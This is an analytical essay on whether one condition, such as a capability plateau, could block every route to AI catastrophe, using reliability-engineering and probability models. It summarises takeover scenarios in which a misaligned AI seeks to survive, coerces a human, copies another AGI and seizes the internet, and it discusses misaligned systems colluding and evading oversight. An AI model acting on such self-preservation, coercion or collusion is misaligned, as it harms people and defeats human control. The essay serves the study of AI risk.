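# Conditions that would block every route to AI catastrophe at once

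## The argument that many separate routes lead to AI catastrophe

Many researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could lead to catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction, near-extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited AI researchers in history according to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025).

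Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats the most competent humans at every kind of mental work and can pursue complex goals on its own for long periods. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested picturing it as a "country of geniuses" that appears somewhere in the world around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman.

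The rest of the world could fear several things about such a country. The geniuses might have aims of their own and seize power (misalignment). Somebody might get them to build a weapon (misuse). Other states might start a war to stop whoever controls them (multipolar conflict). Or the geniuses might do everyone's work so well and so cheaply that eventually nobody else had a say in anything (gradual disempowerment). Each of these is a route, or distinct causal path, from advanced AI to catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a synthesis of the scientific evidence, instead has three categories, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*: malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks.

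### The four routes

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its builders did not intend. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the usual reasoning to two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals call for similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. A very capable system with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, would then have reason to get rid of people who might switch it off. In a more detailed story by Critch and Tsimerman, a social media company runs a system trained to imitate people, and the system picks up a human-like drive to survive. It obtains robots from a manufacturer as a publicity stunt, uses one to bribe and frighten an employee of another company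 into copying that company's AGI, and has the copy take over the internet. The AIs and their human allies win the war that follows, and the AIs build a robot economy that does not need people.

Misuse could lead to catastrophe even if the AI does what its user asks. The user might be a small group that gains control of AGI and uses it to dominate the world, or a few people who want to kill everyone. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people like the latter rehearse a worldwide attack in AI-built simulations until they have removed the points of failure, and then carry it out. Biological weapons are a common worry. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models can already guide motivated users to develop them. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks,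 and Safeguards*, however, the International AI Safety Report leaves open how much such abilities raise the real-world risk, because there are practical barriers to producing the weapons. Even with good instructions, somebody still has to make the pathogen, and it has to kill almost everyone.

In multipolar conflict, AI causes or worsens a war among powerful actors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point to a motive for preventive war. If a government believes that AGI will give its owner a lead large enough to dominate the world (a decisive strategic advantage), and that a rival is about to build it first, it has reason to attack before the rival succeeds, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise to hold back. AI could also help armed forces find an enemy's missile submarines, and a state that fears losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike has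 less time to think before using them. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of this route, leaders who want to look tough program red lines into fleets of drones. One small violation sets off an automatic counterattack, which crosses a deeper line, and the exchange grows into a world war that no leader can call off without looking weak.

Gradual disempowerment is the least dramatic route and perhaps the hardest to picture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI could remove that dependence. Firms that replace staff with AI undercut firms that do not. Wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies cater to them less. Governments come to live off taxes on AI profits, much as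 some oil states live off oil, and lose a reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Once AI runs the police and the army, a government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. In the milder version, people stay prosperous but lose their influence. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford to live.

This could happen without anyone intending it, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems would not be enough. They argue that if the state taxed the machines and shared out the money, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This shows how the remedy could fail, but not that it must. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the counterargument that people do not generally seem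 to lose power by owning software far more capable than they are, and that they could make AI systems compete for their trust. Kasirzadeh describes a related process in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until one shock causes a collapse.

### The disjunctive argument and its history

People who think AI catastrophe is likely often argue disjunctively, on the grounds that any one of several routes is enough to cause it. Sceptics more often describe a conjunction, a chain of events that must all happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on an effective altruism forum, explains that a disaster requiring all of several conditions can be no more probable than the least probable of them, while a disaster that any one of them would cause is at least as probable as the most probable. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe from power-seeking AI as a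 conjunction of six conditions. The two forms can also combine, since each route may itself be a chain of events.

The argument is appealing because it survives the refutation of any single route. If engineers solve alignment, terrorists, wars and a slow loss of human influence would remain as possible causes of catastrophe, and a sceptic would have to rule out each of them too.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) answered critics who said the danger depended on a long series of events: an AI escapes containment, becomes powerful enough to take over, and does so before anyone notices. He described four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage. Hardware might run ahead of software, so that the first good algorithm could immediately run as thousands or millions of copies. Machines might design faster machines, which then design still faster ones. An AI might repeatedly improve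 its own intelligence. Or society might gradually hand over jobs to automated systems because they are cheaper, with no sudden jump in ability. Blocking one of these paths, he wrote, would not be enough. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala (2019) added that an AI could wreck the world without having the power to dominate it, and that its makers might release it on purpose, in which case it would not need to escape.

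In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger compiled a much longer list. It includes several dozen scenarios, from computer viruses with limited intelligence to the breakdown of a benevolent AI that already governs the world. They concluded that no single solution could cover them all. The length of the list alone does not establish this, because many scenarios may share a premise, and removing that premise would rule out all of them.

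The most pessimistic version comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (posted as So8res, 2022), he argued that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival is the narrow target, not ruin, as some readers had taken him to mean. He therefore listed, in three groups, the things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

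- The state of the world has to allow a rescue. There must be some way to use an early AGI that prevents the world from being destroyed, a leading organisation must know of it and accept it, and that organisation must have time to carry it out without governments getting in the way. This very likely requires either one developer that is several years ahead or a set of cautious and friendly competitors.
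- Researchers have to solve alignment well enough for good people to use AGI to good effect. They must see every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.
- The organisation that gets there first has to behave well. Its managers must tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under great time pressure, and its staff must notice warning signs and avoid splits and leaks.

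If all three groups must go right, a failure in any one of them is enough for ruin. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Soares's, that each group had a 40% chance of going right, independently of the others. All three would then go right only 6.4% of the time. Soares puts the overall probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, counting only misalignment. He left out misuse because he thought a world that had cleared all these hurdles would probably handle the rest reasonably well. His "disjunctive" therefore refers to many ways to fail on a single route, misalignment.

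Soares himself raised the objection that the items are correlated, since a civilisation able to solve one of these problems is more likely to be able to solve the others. He agreed, but said his whole argument would fail only if humanity became much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. In the comments, a reader called titotal pointed out that the list assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human scientific ability is an accident of evolution and should be easy to surpass. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook some 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of practice against itself. He called this a strong hint and not a proof, which seems fair, because a program can play millions of games of Go inside a computer but cannot rehearse a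 war against humanity as easily or as exactly.

More recent writers have applied the argument to routes that differ in kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five risks: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of aligned AGI, preventive war, an accumulation of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AIs that obey their users. They define a catastrophe as the death of at least 100 million people or something comparably bad. They argue that the five risks rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. They add that a technical solution to alignment would by itself remove only the first. Critch and Tsimerman reach a similar conclusion by sorting every way AI could kill all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intended the killing (states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody). They note that survival therefore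 requires preventing all five.

### Adding up independent routes

Two routes are independent if learning whether one of them leads to catastrophe would not change the probability that the other does. Suppose that each of the four routes has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and that all are independent. Each then has a 90% chance of ending harmlessly, and the chance that all four do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The chance of catastrophe by at least one route is

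1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439, or about 34%.

Adding the four figures gives 40%, which is too high because it double-counts cases in which several routes would each have been enough. The argument is hard to refute because a sceptic who completely refutes one route lowers the combined probability only from 34% to 27%, and refuting a second still leaves 19%.

The argument is weakest where it treats the routes as independent, because correlation between them changes the total risk. AI Impacts, a research group, warns that its ten arguments often do not describe independent scenarios, and that some describe the same causal pathway in different terms. Even distinct routes can affect one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence on AI can weaken a society's protection against sudden catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can speed up the loss of human influence.

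### One fact that would close all four routes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede in a footnote that their five risks share one assumption, that AI will become substantially more capable. They take it for granted because the people they are arguing against accept it too. Someone who rejects it does not need to refute the risks one at a time. A reader discussing *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala's posts on the forum LessWrong, wrote that with so many different scenarios, almost no single intervention could stop them all. The two exceptions the reader named were destroying all computers and creating, as soon as possible, a friendly AI that governs the world.

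The disjunctive argument leaves open whether a single condition could make all four routes very unlikely at once. Such a condition would be a common-mode defeater, to adapt a term from reliability engineering. There are five main candidates. AI capabilities might reach a plateau, a lasting halt caused by technical or economic limits. Diffusion, the spread of AI into use by firms, governments and individuals, might be slow enough for societies to adapt as it happens. The major powers might agree to stop or limit AI development, and keep to the agreement. Governments might control the advanced chips needed to train and run AI, and so decide who can build dangerous systems. Or the first actor with decisive AI might mean well and use it to prevent anyone from causing a catastrophe.

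## What it takes for one condition to block every route

### Why backup systems fail together

The term "common-mode" comes from engineers who study why backups fail at the same time as the things they back up. A nuclear plant may have two pumps that can each cool the reactor, so that losing one does no harm. But the second pump is little help if whatever stopped the first stops it too, such as a flood in the room they share or a mechanic who made the same mistake on both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) defines it as several components failing from shared root causes. Most plant safety studies completed shortly before then had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage.

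In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a mistake in a maintenance procedure. The coupling factor is the shared feature that exposes all the components to that fault, such as the same staff, design or location. Common-mode failures are common-cause failures in which the components also fail in the same way.

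Engineers most often put numbers on this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. In its simplest form, if each of two pumps fails with probability p, both fail with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose that p is 0.01. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Suppose instead that a tenth of failures have a shared cause. Both pumps then fail from a shared cause with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and from separate causes with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the independent figure. A third pump hardly helps, because the probability that a shared cause disables all three is still 0.001. If the pumps failed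 independently, a third would cut the probability of losing them all to 0.000001.

A tenth is a fairly cautious value. The IAEA guide gives 0.1 as an example of a presumably conservative value for a first pass. Rausand and Lundteigen cite a checklist in an international standard that yields 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves, though they note that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

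Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to AI safeguards. If ten safety techniques each fail independently with probability 0.1, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. After comparing seven real techniques, they tentatively conclude that many conditions that would defeat one would also defeat others.

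### From safeguards to dangers

In the disjunctive argument, redundancy makes catastrophe more likely, because any one of the four routes is enough to cause it. A single condition that blocked all four would be like a flood that disables all the redundant pumps that keep a reactor safe. One way to find such a condition is to look for coupling factors, which are things that every route depends on. Very capable AI is the obvious example. Wide use of AI is a less reliable one, since a misaligned system could start a takeover from inside the laboratory that built it, before anybody outside had used it.

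The analogy is imperfect. Two pumps from the same factory plainly have a lot in common, whereas people make the disjunctive argument because the routes seem so different. Engineers can estimate beta from records of past breakdowns, but there are no records of past AI catastrophes. Anyone who proposes a condition that would block every route therefore has to argue separately that it would block each one.

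Call the condition D. It is a common-mode defeater if, over some stated period, catastrophe by each route is very unlikely given D and would not be very unlikely without it. In symbols, for every route R,

P(R | D) ≤ ε,

where ε is some small number. If ε is 0.5%, the probability of catastrophe that remains even though D holds (the leak) is at most 4 × 0.5% = 2%. That is true however the routes are correlated, provided the four are all the routes there are. The leak also cannot be smaller than the probability of the likeliest route. If three routes stand at 0.5% and the fourth at 10%, the leak is at least 10%, and further work on the other three will not bring it below that.

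The words "would not be very unlikely without it" are needed because otherwise somebody who already thinks AI catastrophe very unlikely could count an unrelated condition, such as a wet summer in Paris, as a defeater. The stated period matters because few conditions last for ever.

Several useful things fall short of this definition. A partial defeater blocks only some routes. A delay mostly changes the date. If the world paused AI development for ten years and learned nothing, it would face much the same dangers afterward. A reduction makes every route somewhat less likely. Halving four independent 10% routes to 5% each would lower the combined probability from 34% to about 19%, roughly the same as closing two of them. A government might be equally happy with both results, but neither would settle whether catastrophe is likely, because a believer could still point to the remaining routes.

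### Stopping the system or stopping the harm

Upstream conditions prevent dangerous AI from existing, while downstream conditions keep it from causing a catastrophe once it exists. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts the ways humanity might survive by the same distinction. Scientific barriers or a ban might stop extremely powerful AI from ever appearing. If it does appear, people might survive because its goals keep it from destroying them, or because they can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to.

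An upstream condition is more likely to block every route because it removes something they all need. A downstream condition usually has to block each route separately. Better defences against engineered viruses, for instance, don't help voters whose government no longer needs them. Some conditions could be either. Control of chips is upstream if it stops everyone from training a dangerous system, and downstream if it only determines who may run one.

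Even an upstream condition can leave a route open. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne acknowledge that an AI race might lead the United States and China into nuclear conflict even if neither ever develops powerful AI. The motive for preventive war that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe depends on what a government believes about its rival's progress. A technical plateau that nobody knew about would leave that motive in place, so governments would have to know about the plateau and believe it was real before it could block the conflict route.

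### Testing conditions against the routes

The table applies the definition to five conditions. "Narrower" means that a condition makes a route harder to follow without closing it.

| Condition | Misalignment | Misuse | Multipolar conflict | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI beyond the level of 2010 | Closed | Closed | Closed, if governments believe it | Closed |
| Solved alignment | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
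| Vaccines for everyone against any new pathogen | Slightly narrower | Narrower | Slightly narrower | Open |
| Ban on releasing model weights | Open | Narrower | Open | Open |
| Balance among many AI systems | Narrower | Narrower | Open, perhaps wider | Open, perhaps wider |

Only the top row passes. Dung and Mai use it as an example of a safety measure that would work but that nobody would adopt. AI systems from 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but better ones are so useful that many people would keep building them.

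**Solved alignment.** Even if engineers could make any AI system reliably pursue its users' goals, *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AGI would work towards bad outcomes whenever those goals were malicious or merely thoughtless. The paper also doubts that any human can be trusted with so much power. Alignment might even make misuse worse, because an aspiring dictator gets more from an army that always obeys. Two hostile governments with perfectly obedient AI could still go to war. Alignment would not stop gradual disempowerment either, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

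A different and more demanding condition is that AI serves humanity as a whole and overrules its user when the two conflict. Such an AI would refuse to help a terrorist and would warn people before they lost their influence, and one could argue that any truly aligned AI would do the same. This condition would block more routes, but someone would have to work out what humanity as a whole wants, and every developer would have to build AI this way, including those who would prefer an obedient soldier.

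**Universal vaccine capacity.** Suppose that every country could design, make and distribute a vaccine against any new pathogen within weeks. This would remove much of the danger from pathogens used as weapons. Because a misaligned AI or a government at war might also use them, the vaccines would narrow three routes a little, but each attacker could turn to something else. Vaccines might not be enough even against disease. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) illustrates layered defence with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce the risk of infection although none is fully effective alone.

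**A ban on releasing model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards, so a ban on publishing weights would hinder a small group planning an attack. It would do less to stop theft and nothing about weights already in circulation. Companies and governments that lawfully held weights could still misuse them, and a misaligned system could still act against its developers. Firms could still replace their staff with AI rented over the internet, so the route to disempowerment would be about as open as before.

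**A balance among many AI systems.** This is the hardest case, because such a balance could conceivably protect people from AI that is both powerful and misaligned. Dung, in a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, imagines many superhuman systems, some or all of them misaligned and out of human control. If one tried to take over, the others might stop it. Something similar may explain why no human being has destroyed humanity so far, because no individual is able to and large groups that wanted to would find it hard to coordinate. Dung thinks that, in the ideal case, people might be as safe as if powerful AI had never appeared.

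Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible way to survive and offer a simple model. It assumes, for illustration, that each superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain, the aligned ones might secure about half of all resources, and people would survive on that share. A cautious person would prefer half for certain to a 50% chance of everything or nothing.

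They then give reasons to doubt the model. The systems might fight, misaligned systems might be able to destroy humanity easily even with aligned ones around, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities. They also note that deterrence needs opponents of roughly comparable power. This is a serious problem if all the systems are misaligned, because they could deter one another and still agree to divide up what belongs to people.

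A balance also does little to block the other routes. The balance of power in Europe did not prevent the First World War. Competition drives gradual disempowerment, so many rival AI systems, each running firms that try to undercut the others, might speed it up.

### Blocking by definition

A condition can also close a route merely through its wording. The condition "AI never causes a catastrophe" has zero leak, but it is useless for estimating risk because the probability that it holds is one minus the probability of catastrophe, the very quantity to be estimated. A condition blocks by mechanism when we can explain what would stop each route and people could in principle check whether the condition holds without first seeing how history turns out. The limit to 2010-level AI qualifies, since inspectors could examine the systems in use.

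The technical plateau in *AI Survival Stories* is somewhere between these two. Progress stops because the science proves too hard, but Cappelen and colleagues also interpret the term "strongly", so that it excludes any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by going rogue or through misuse by terrorists. In a footnote, they consider a fairly weak AI that enables an already very powerful terrorist organisation to destroy humanity, and suggest that this could count as destruction by something other than AI. On that reading, neither case is an AI catastrophe that happens despite a plateau, because the first means there was no plateau and the second does not count as an AI catastrophe.

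The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh builds on Kasirzadeh's account of slowly weakening institutions to object that a technical plateau would not protect people from harms that accumulate. Vredenburgh compares this process to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. Any bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so nothing visibly went wrong and nobody tightened the rules. Eventually reserves were so low that one shock could bring down many banks. AI of limited ability, spread through the economy, politics and the armed forces, might weaken societies in a similar way, and a halt in capability growth would not remove the AI already in use.

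Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model can include such cases because it covers a few thousand years. They write that if relatively weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, this "would not count as a 'technical plateau' on our ...", because the AI would have been powerful enough to cause extinction.

The reply is consistent, and their arithmetic still holds as long as whoever estimates the chance of a plateau uses the word in the same strong sense. But this sense makes a plateau much harder to recognise, because evidence that AI had stopped improving would no longer be enough. One would also need to know that the AI already in use could not wear societies down over centuries, which Vredenburgh doubts.

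Dung makes the related point that one can always complete a list of survival stories by adding an item that covers every safe future not yet mentioned. This does not help anyone estimate a probability, because nobody can say how likely that item is without some concrete idea of what it contains.

Whether a condition blocks every route also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude loss of control alone, in which AI systems hold political power but may allow people much freedom in their private lives. A plateau that prevented every catastrophe they count might therefore still allow this milder kind of gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats that outcome as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means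 of regaining their influence. A condition could thus close this route either by keeping people influential or by ensuring that they could always regain lost influence.

### Stronger conditions are less likely to hold

Making a condition stronger closes more routes, but it also makes the condition harder to satisfy. Consider three ceilings on what AI can do.

1. No AI ever becomes more intelligent than people. This leaves a large gap, because Cappelen and colleagues note that millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could also threaten humanity.
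2. In addition, no AI can destroy humanity, alone or in large numbers, or enable a small group to do so.
3. In addition, no AI can slowly wear down institutions or make human labour unnecessary.

Each ceiling includes everything in the one above it, so it cannot be more probable than that one. Bans follow the same pattern. Cappelen and colleagues describe a ban on systems more powerful than today's, a ban on all machine learning, and a ban on artificial computation that might even outlaw programming languages. A broader ban would let fewer dangerous systems through, but fewer governments would be likely to sign it.

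People can easily argue for a weak condition and then claim the benefits of a strong one. Suppose the first ceiling has a 30% chance of holding and a leak of 20%, while the third has a 5% chance of holding and a leak of 1% (these numbers are invented). Someone who has good evidence that progress is slowing, and also thinks sufficiently weak AI is harmless, might combine the first ceiling's 30% with the third's 1% and get a 29.7% chance that AI stalls and no catastrophe follows. The correct figures are 24% for the first ceiling and about 5% for the third.

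## How blocking conditions limit the overall probability

### A ceiling that extra routes cannot pass

Let C stand for catastrophe by any route, and D for a condition that would block them all. In any future D either holds or fails, so

P(C) = P(D) × P(C | D) + P(not D) × P(C | not D).

P(C | D) is the leak. P(C | not D), the chance of catastrophe if D fails, is hard to estimate, but one can limit the total without knowing it. No probability is greater than 1, so even if catastrophe were certain whenever D failed,

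P(C) ≤ 1 − P(D) × (1 − leak).

The right-hand side is a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose D has a 60% chance of holding and no leak. Suppose also that if D fails, each of the four routes has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others. Each route then has an overall probability of 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. Four fully independent routes at 10% each gave a total of about 34%, but here

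P(C) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 27%,

and the ceiling is 40%. The total is lower because the dangers bunch together in the 40% of futures where D fails. More of those futures contain two or three routes that would each have been enough, and humanity can only be ruined once. Anyone who learned that misuse was going to cause a catastrophe could infer that D had failed, and would have to raise the other three routes from 10% to 25%.

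The gap widens as the list of routes gets longer.

| Routes, each with a 10% overall probability | Total if all are independent | Total if D can block them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 39.9% |

If the routes to catastrophe are independent, adding more of them can bring the estimated total probability arbitrarily close to 100%. But if condition D would block every route and has a 60% chance of holding, the total cannot exceed 40%, however many routes are added.

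The leak also has to cover the extra routes. With a leak of 5%, the total for four routes rises to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.27, or about 30%, and the ceiling rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.95 = 43%. If someone then thinks of a fifth route that D would not block, both the leak and the ceiling go up. A long list of scenarios is therefore useful to someone who already believes in D mainly for finding routes that D would not block.

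Evidence for a blocking condition can lower the total probability more than refuting individual routes. In the example without a leak, completely refuting two of the four routes would lower the total from 27% to 17.5%. Evidence that raised the probability of D from 60% to 80% would lower it to about 14%, even with all four routes still standing. A condition with only a 10% chance of holding limits the total very little, because the ceiling is still at least 90%. The leak matters more as D becomes more likely. If D is 95% likely and leaks 20% of the time, the ceiling is 24%, and 19 of those 24 percentage points come from the leak.

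The formula is easy to misapply if you lose track of what a figure already includes. Someone who puts misuse at 10% may have allowed for the chance that D holds, as in the example, or may have assumed that powerful AI exists and nothing is blocking it. If all four figures rested on the second assumption, the total would be 0.4 × 34%, or about 14%, roughly half as much.

### Four ways to survive

Several conditions might each be enough to prevent catastrophe. If each one fully prevents it whenever that condition holds, a catastrophe can happen only if they all fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk with a "Swiss cheese" model, in which the four survival stories are layers of protection. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

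- **Technical plateau.** The science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would lead to such AI.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. It need not be a moral saint. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left for outer space, would do. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would last, because companies would have no use for such a system and would go back to work on one they could exploit.
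- **Oversight.** Some powerful AI systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them. Here the worry is that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and that small risks add up over thousands of years.

Only the two plateaus seem to block every route to catastrophe at once. Alignment and oversight, at least as most engineers would understand them, leave room for misuse and war. The model leaves out this remaining risk because it counts a story as successful only if humanity survives AI. This causes no error as long as whoever estimates the probabilities remembers it. Suppose that each of the four stories has a 50% chance of holding after the earlier ones have failed, and that a story that holds still leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 11%, of which 6.25 percentage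 points come from all four stories failing and about 4.7 from catastrophes that happen even though a story holds.

Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people's estimates. Each figure above the table's last row is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories above it have failed. The last row gives the resulting chance that AI destroys humanity.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
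|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The results differ so much because the method multiplies the chances that each story fails. The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely as the pessimist does, and ends up with a chance of destruction 6,561 times lower. Even a single person who is unsure, and puts each story's probability between 5% and 25%, gets a chance of destruction anywhere from 32% to 81% (the paper gives 24% as the lower end, which looks like a mistake).

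Despite this spread, Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least about 5%. Suppose that the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, so the risk is at most 20%. For it to fall below 5%, alignment or oversight would have to succeed more than 75% of the time in the worlds where powerful AI does appear. They think that much confidence is hard to justify, given the difficulties they raise for both alignment and oversight. An engineer who thinks alignment is going well might disagree, and the arithmetic doesn't rule that view out, but the engineer would have to defend a success rate that high.

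### Conditions that fail together

The probability that all four stories fail is

P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail) × P(4 fails | 1, 2 and 3 fail).

Cappelen and colleagues compare this to a game with up to four coin tosses. Humanity survives if the first coin lands heads, and tosses the second coin only if the first lands tails. They also imagine a castaway who could be rescued by either of two companies. The castaway needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not.

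The chance that the second company sends a boat, given that the first has not, may be quite different from its chance of sending one in general. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) supposes that the first company has not come because it has no boat near the island, and that the second could have learned of the castaway either from an SOS signal or from the crew of a passing boat that belonged to the first. With no such boat nearby, only the SOS signal remains, so the second company is now less likely to come as well.

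People who estimate probabilities in stages often forget to judge each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticizing how the statistician Nate Silver estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had multiplied together Trump's chances of getting past each of a series of stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by what he believed about Trump at the start, rather than by what he would believe after watching Trump get through all the earlier ones.

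An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two kinds of world. In a competent world, where governments and companies handle AI well, each of the four survival stories has an 80% chance of success. In an incompetent world each has a 20% chance. Within either world the stories succeed or fail independently, and nobody knows which world they are in, so the odds are even. Each story, considered alone, has a 50% chance. Someone who multiplied four failures at 50% would get 6.25%. But the true probability that all four fail is

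0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 20.6%,

more than three times as much. Nearly all of it comes from the incompetent world.

The stage-by-stage method gives the same answer if one updates after each failure. The first story has a 50% chance. Once it has failed, the odds are four to one that the world is incompetent, and the second story's chance drops to 32%. If that fails too, the third has a 24% chance, and if the third fails, the fourth has about 21%. The moderate optimist in the table is therefore more optimistic than the row of 50s suggests. Someone who still gives oversight an even chance after a ban and alignment have both failed must either have started with a higher figure for oversight or believe that the earlier failures are weak evidence about whether it will work.

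It is reasonable to treat the technical plateau as largely independent of the other survival stories, because whether the science is too hard does not depend much on how well governments behave. If the plateau has an independent 50% chance and only the other three stories depend on competence, the chance that all four fail is 13%. This independence gives the plateau an advantage over the other stories. Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour safety techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even over more reliable ones, and the same reasoning applies to survival stories.

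Bans, alignment and oversight could fail for some of the same reasons. Dung and Mai discuss the "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up, often performance, to make a system safe. A company unwilling to accept that loss might resist a ban and do too little work on alignment and monitoring. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to their four stories structurally independent, but acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap to some extent. For instance, if AI systems are in strategic conflict with people, they will be harder both to align and to control.

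Success with one story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Since nothing terrible has happened, no government bans further development. Ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Without the safety technology, the first AI would have destroyed the city, but that might have led to a ban.

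General competence is also the one variable that Soares thinks could overturn his view. He doubts that humanity will handle AGI with unusual skill, and cites the American government's response to COVID-19, which by his account included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. But he accepts that his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about competence, however many other problems he lists. He mentions another lower limit, the chance that people will learn to run faithful copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI, and so avoid the alignment problem.

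Correlation lowers the chance of survival in Cappelen and colleagues' model, where any one of four successes is enough, but raises it for Soares, because he thinks several things must all go right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity becomes competent about AGI. If it does, each of his three groups of requirements has a 90% chance of going right, and otherwise a 10% chance. Each group then has an 18% chance overall. Multiplying these chances as if they were independent gives a 0.6% chance of survival, but the correct figure is about 7.4%, because the three groups tend to go right or wrong together.

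This is still consistent with Soares's estimate that ruin is more than 90% likely. But by the ceiling formula, anyone with an estimate that high must give less than a 10% chance to a surge of competence that reliably prevents ruin. Much of Soares's pessimism is therefore a judgement about institutions.

### Ways to survive that nobody has listed

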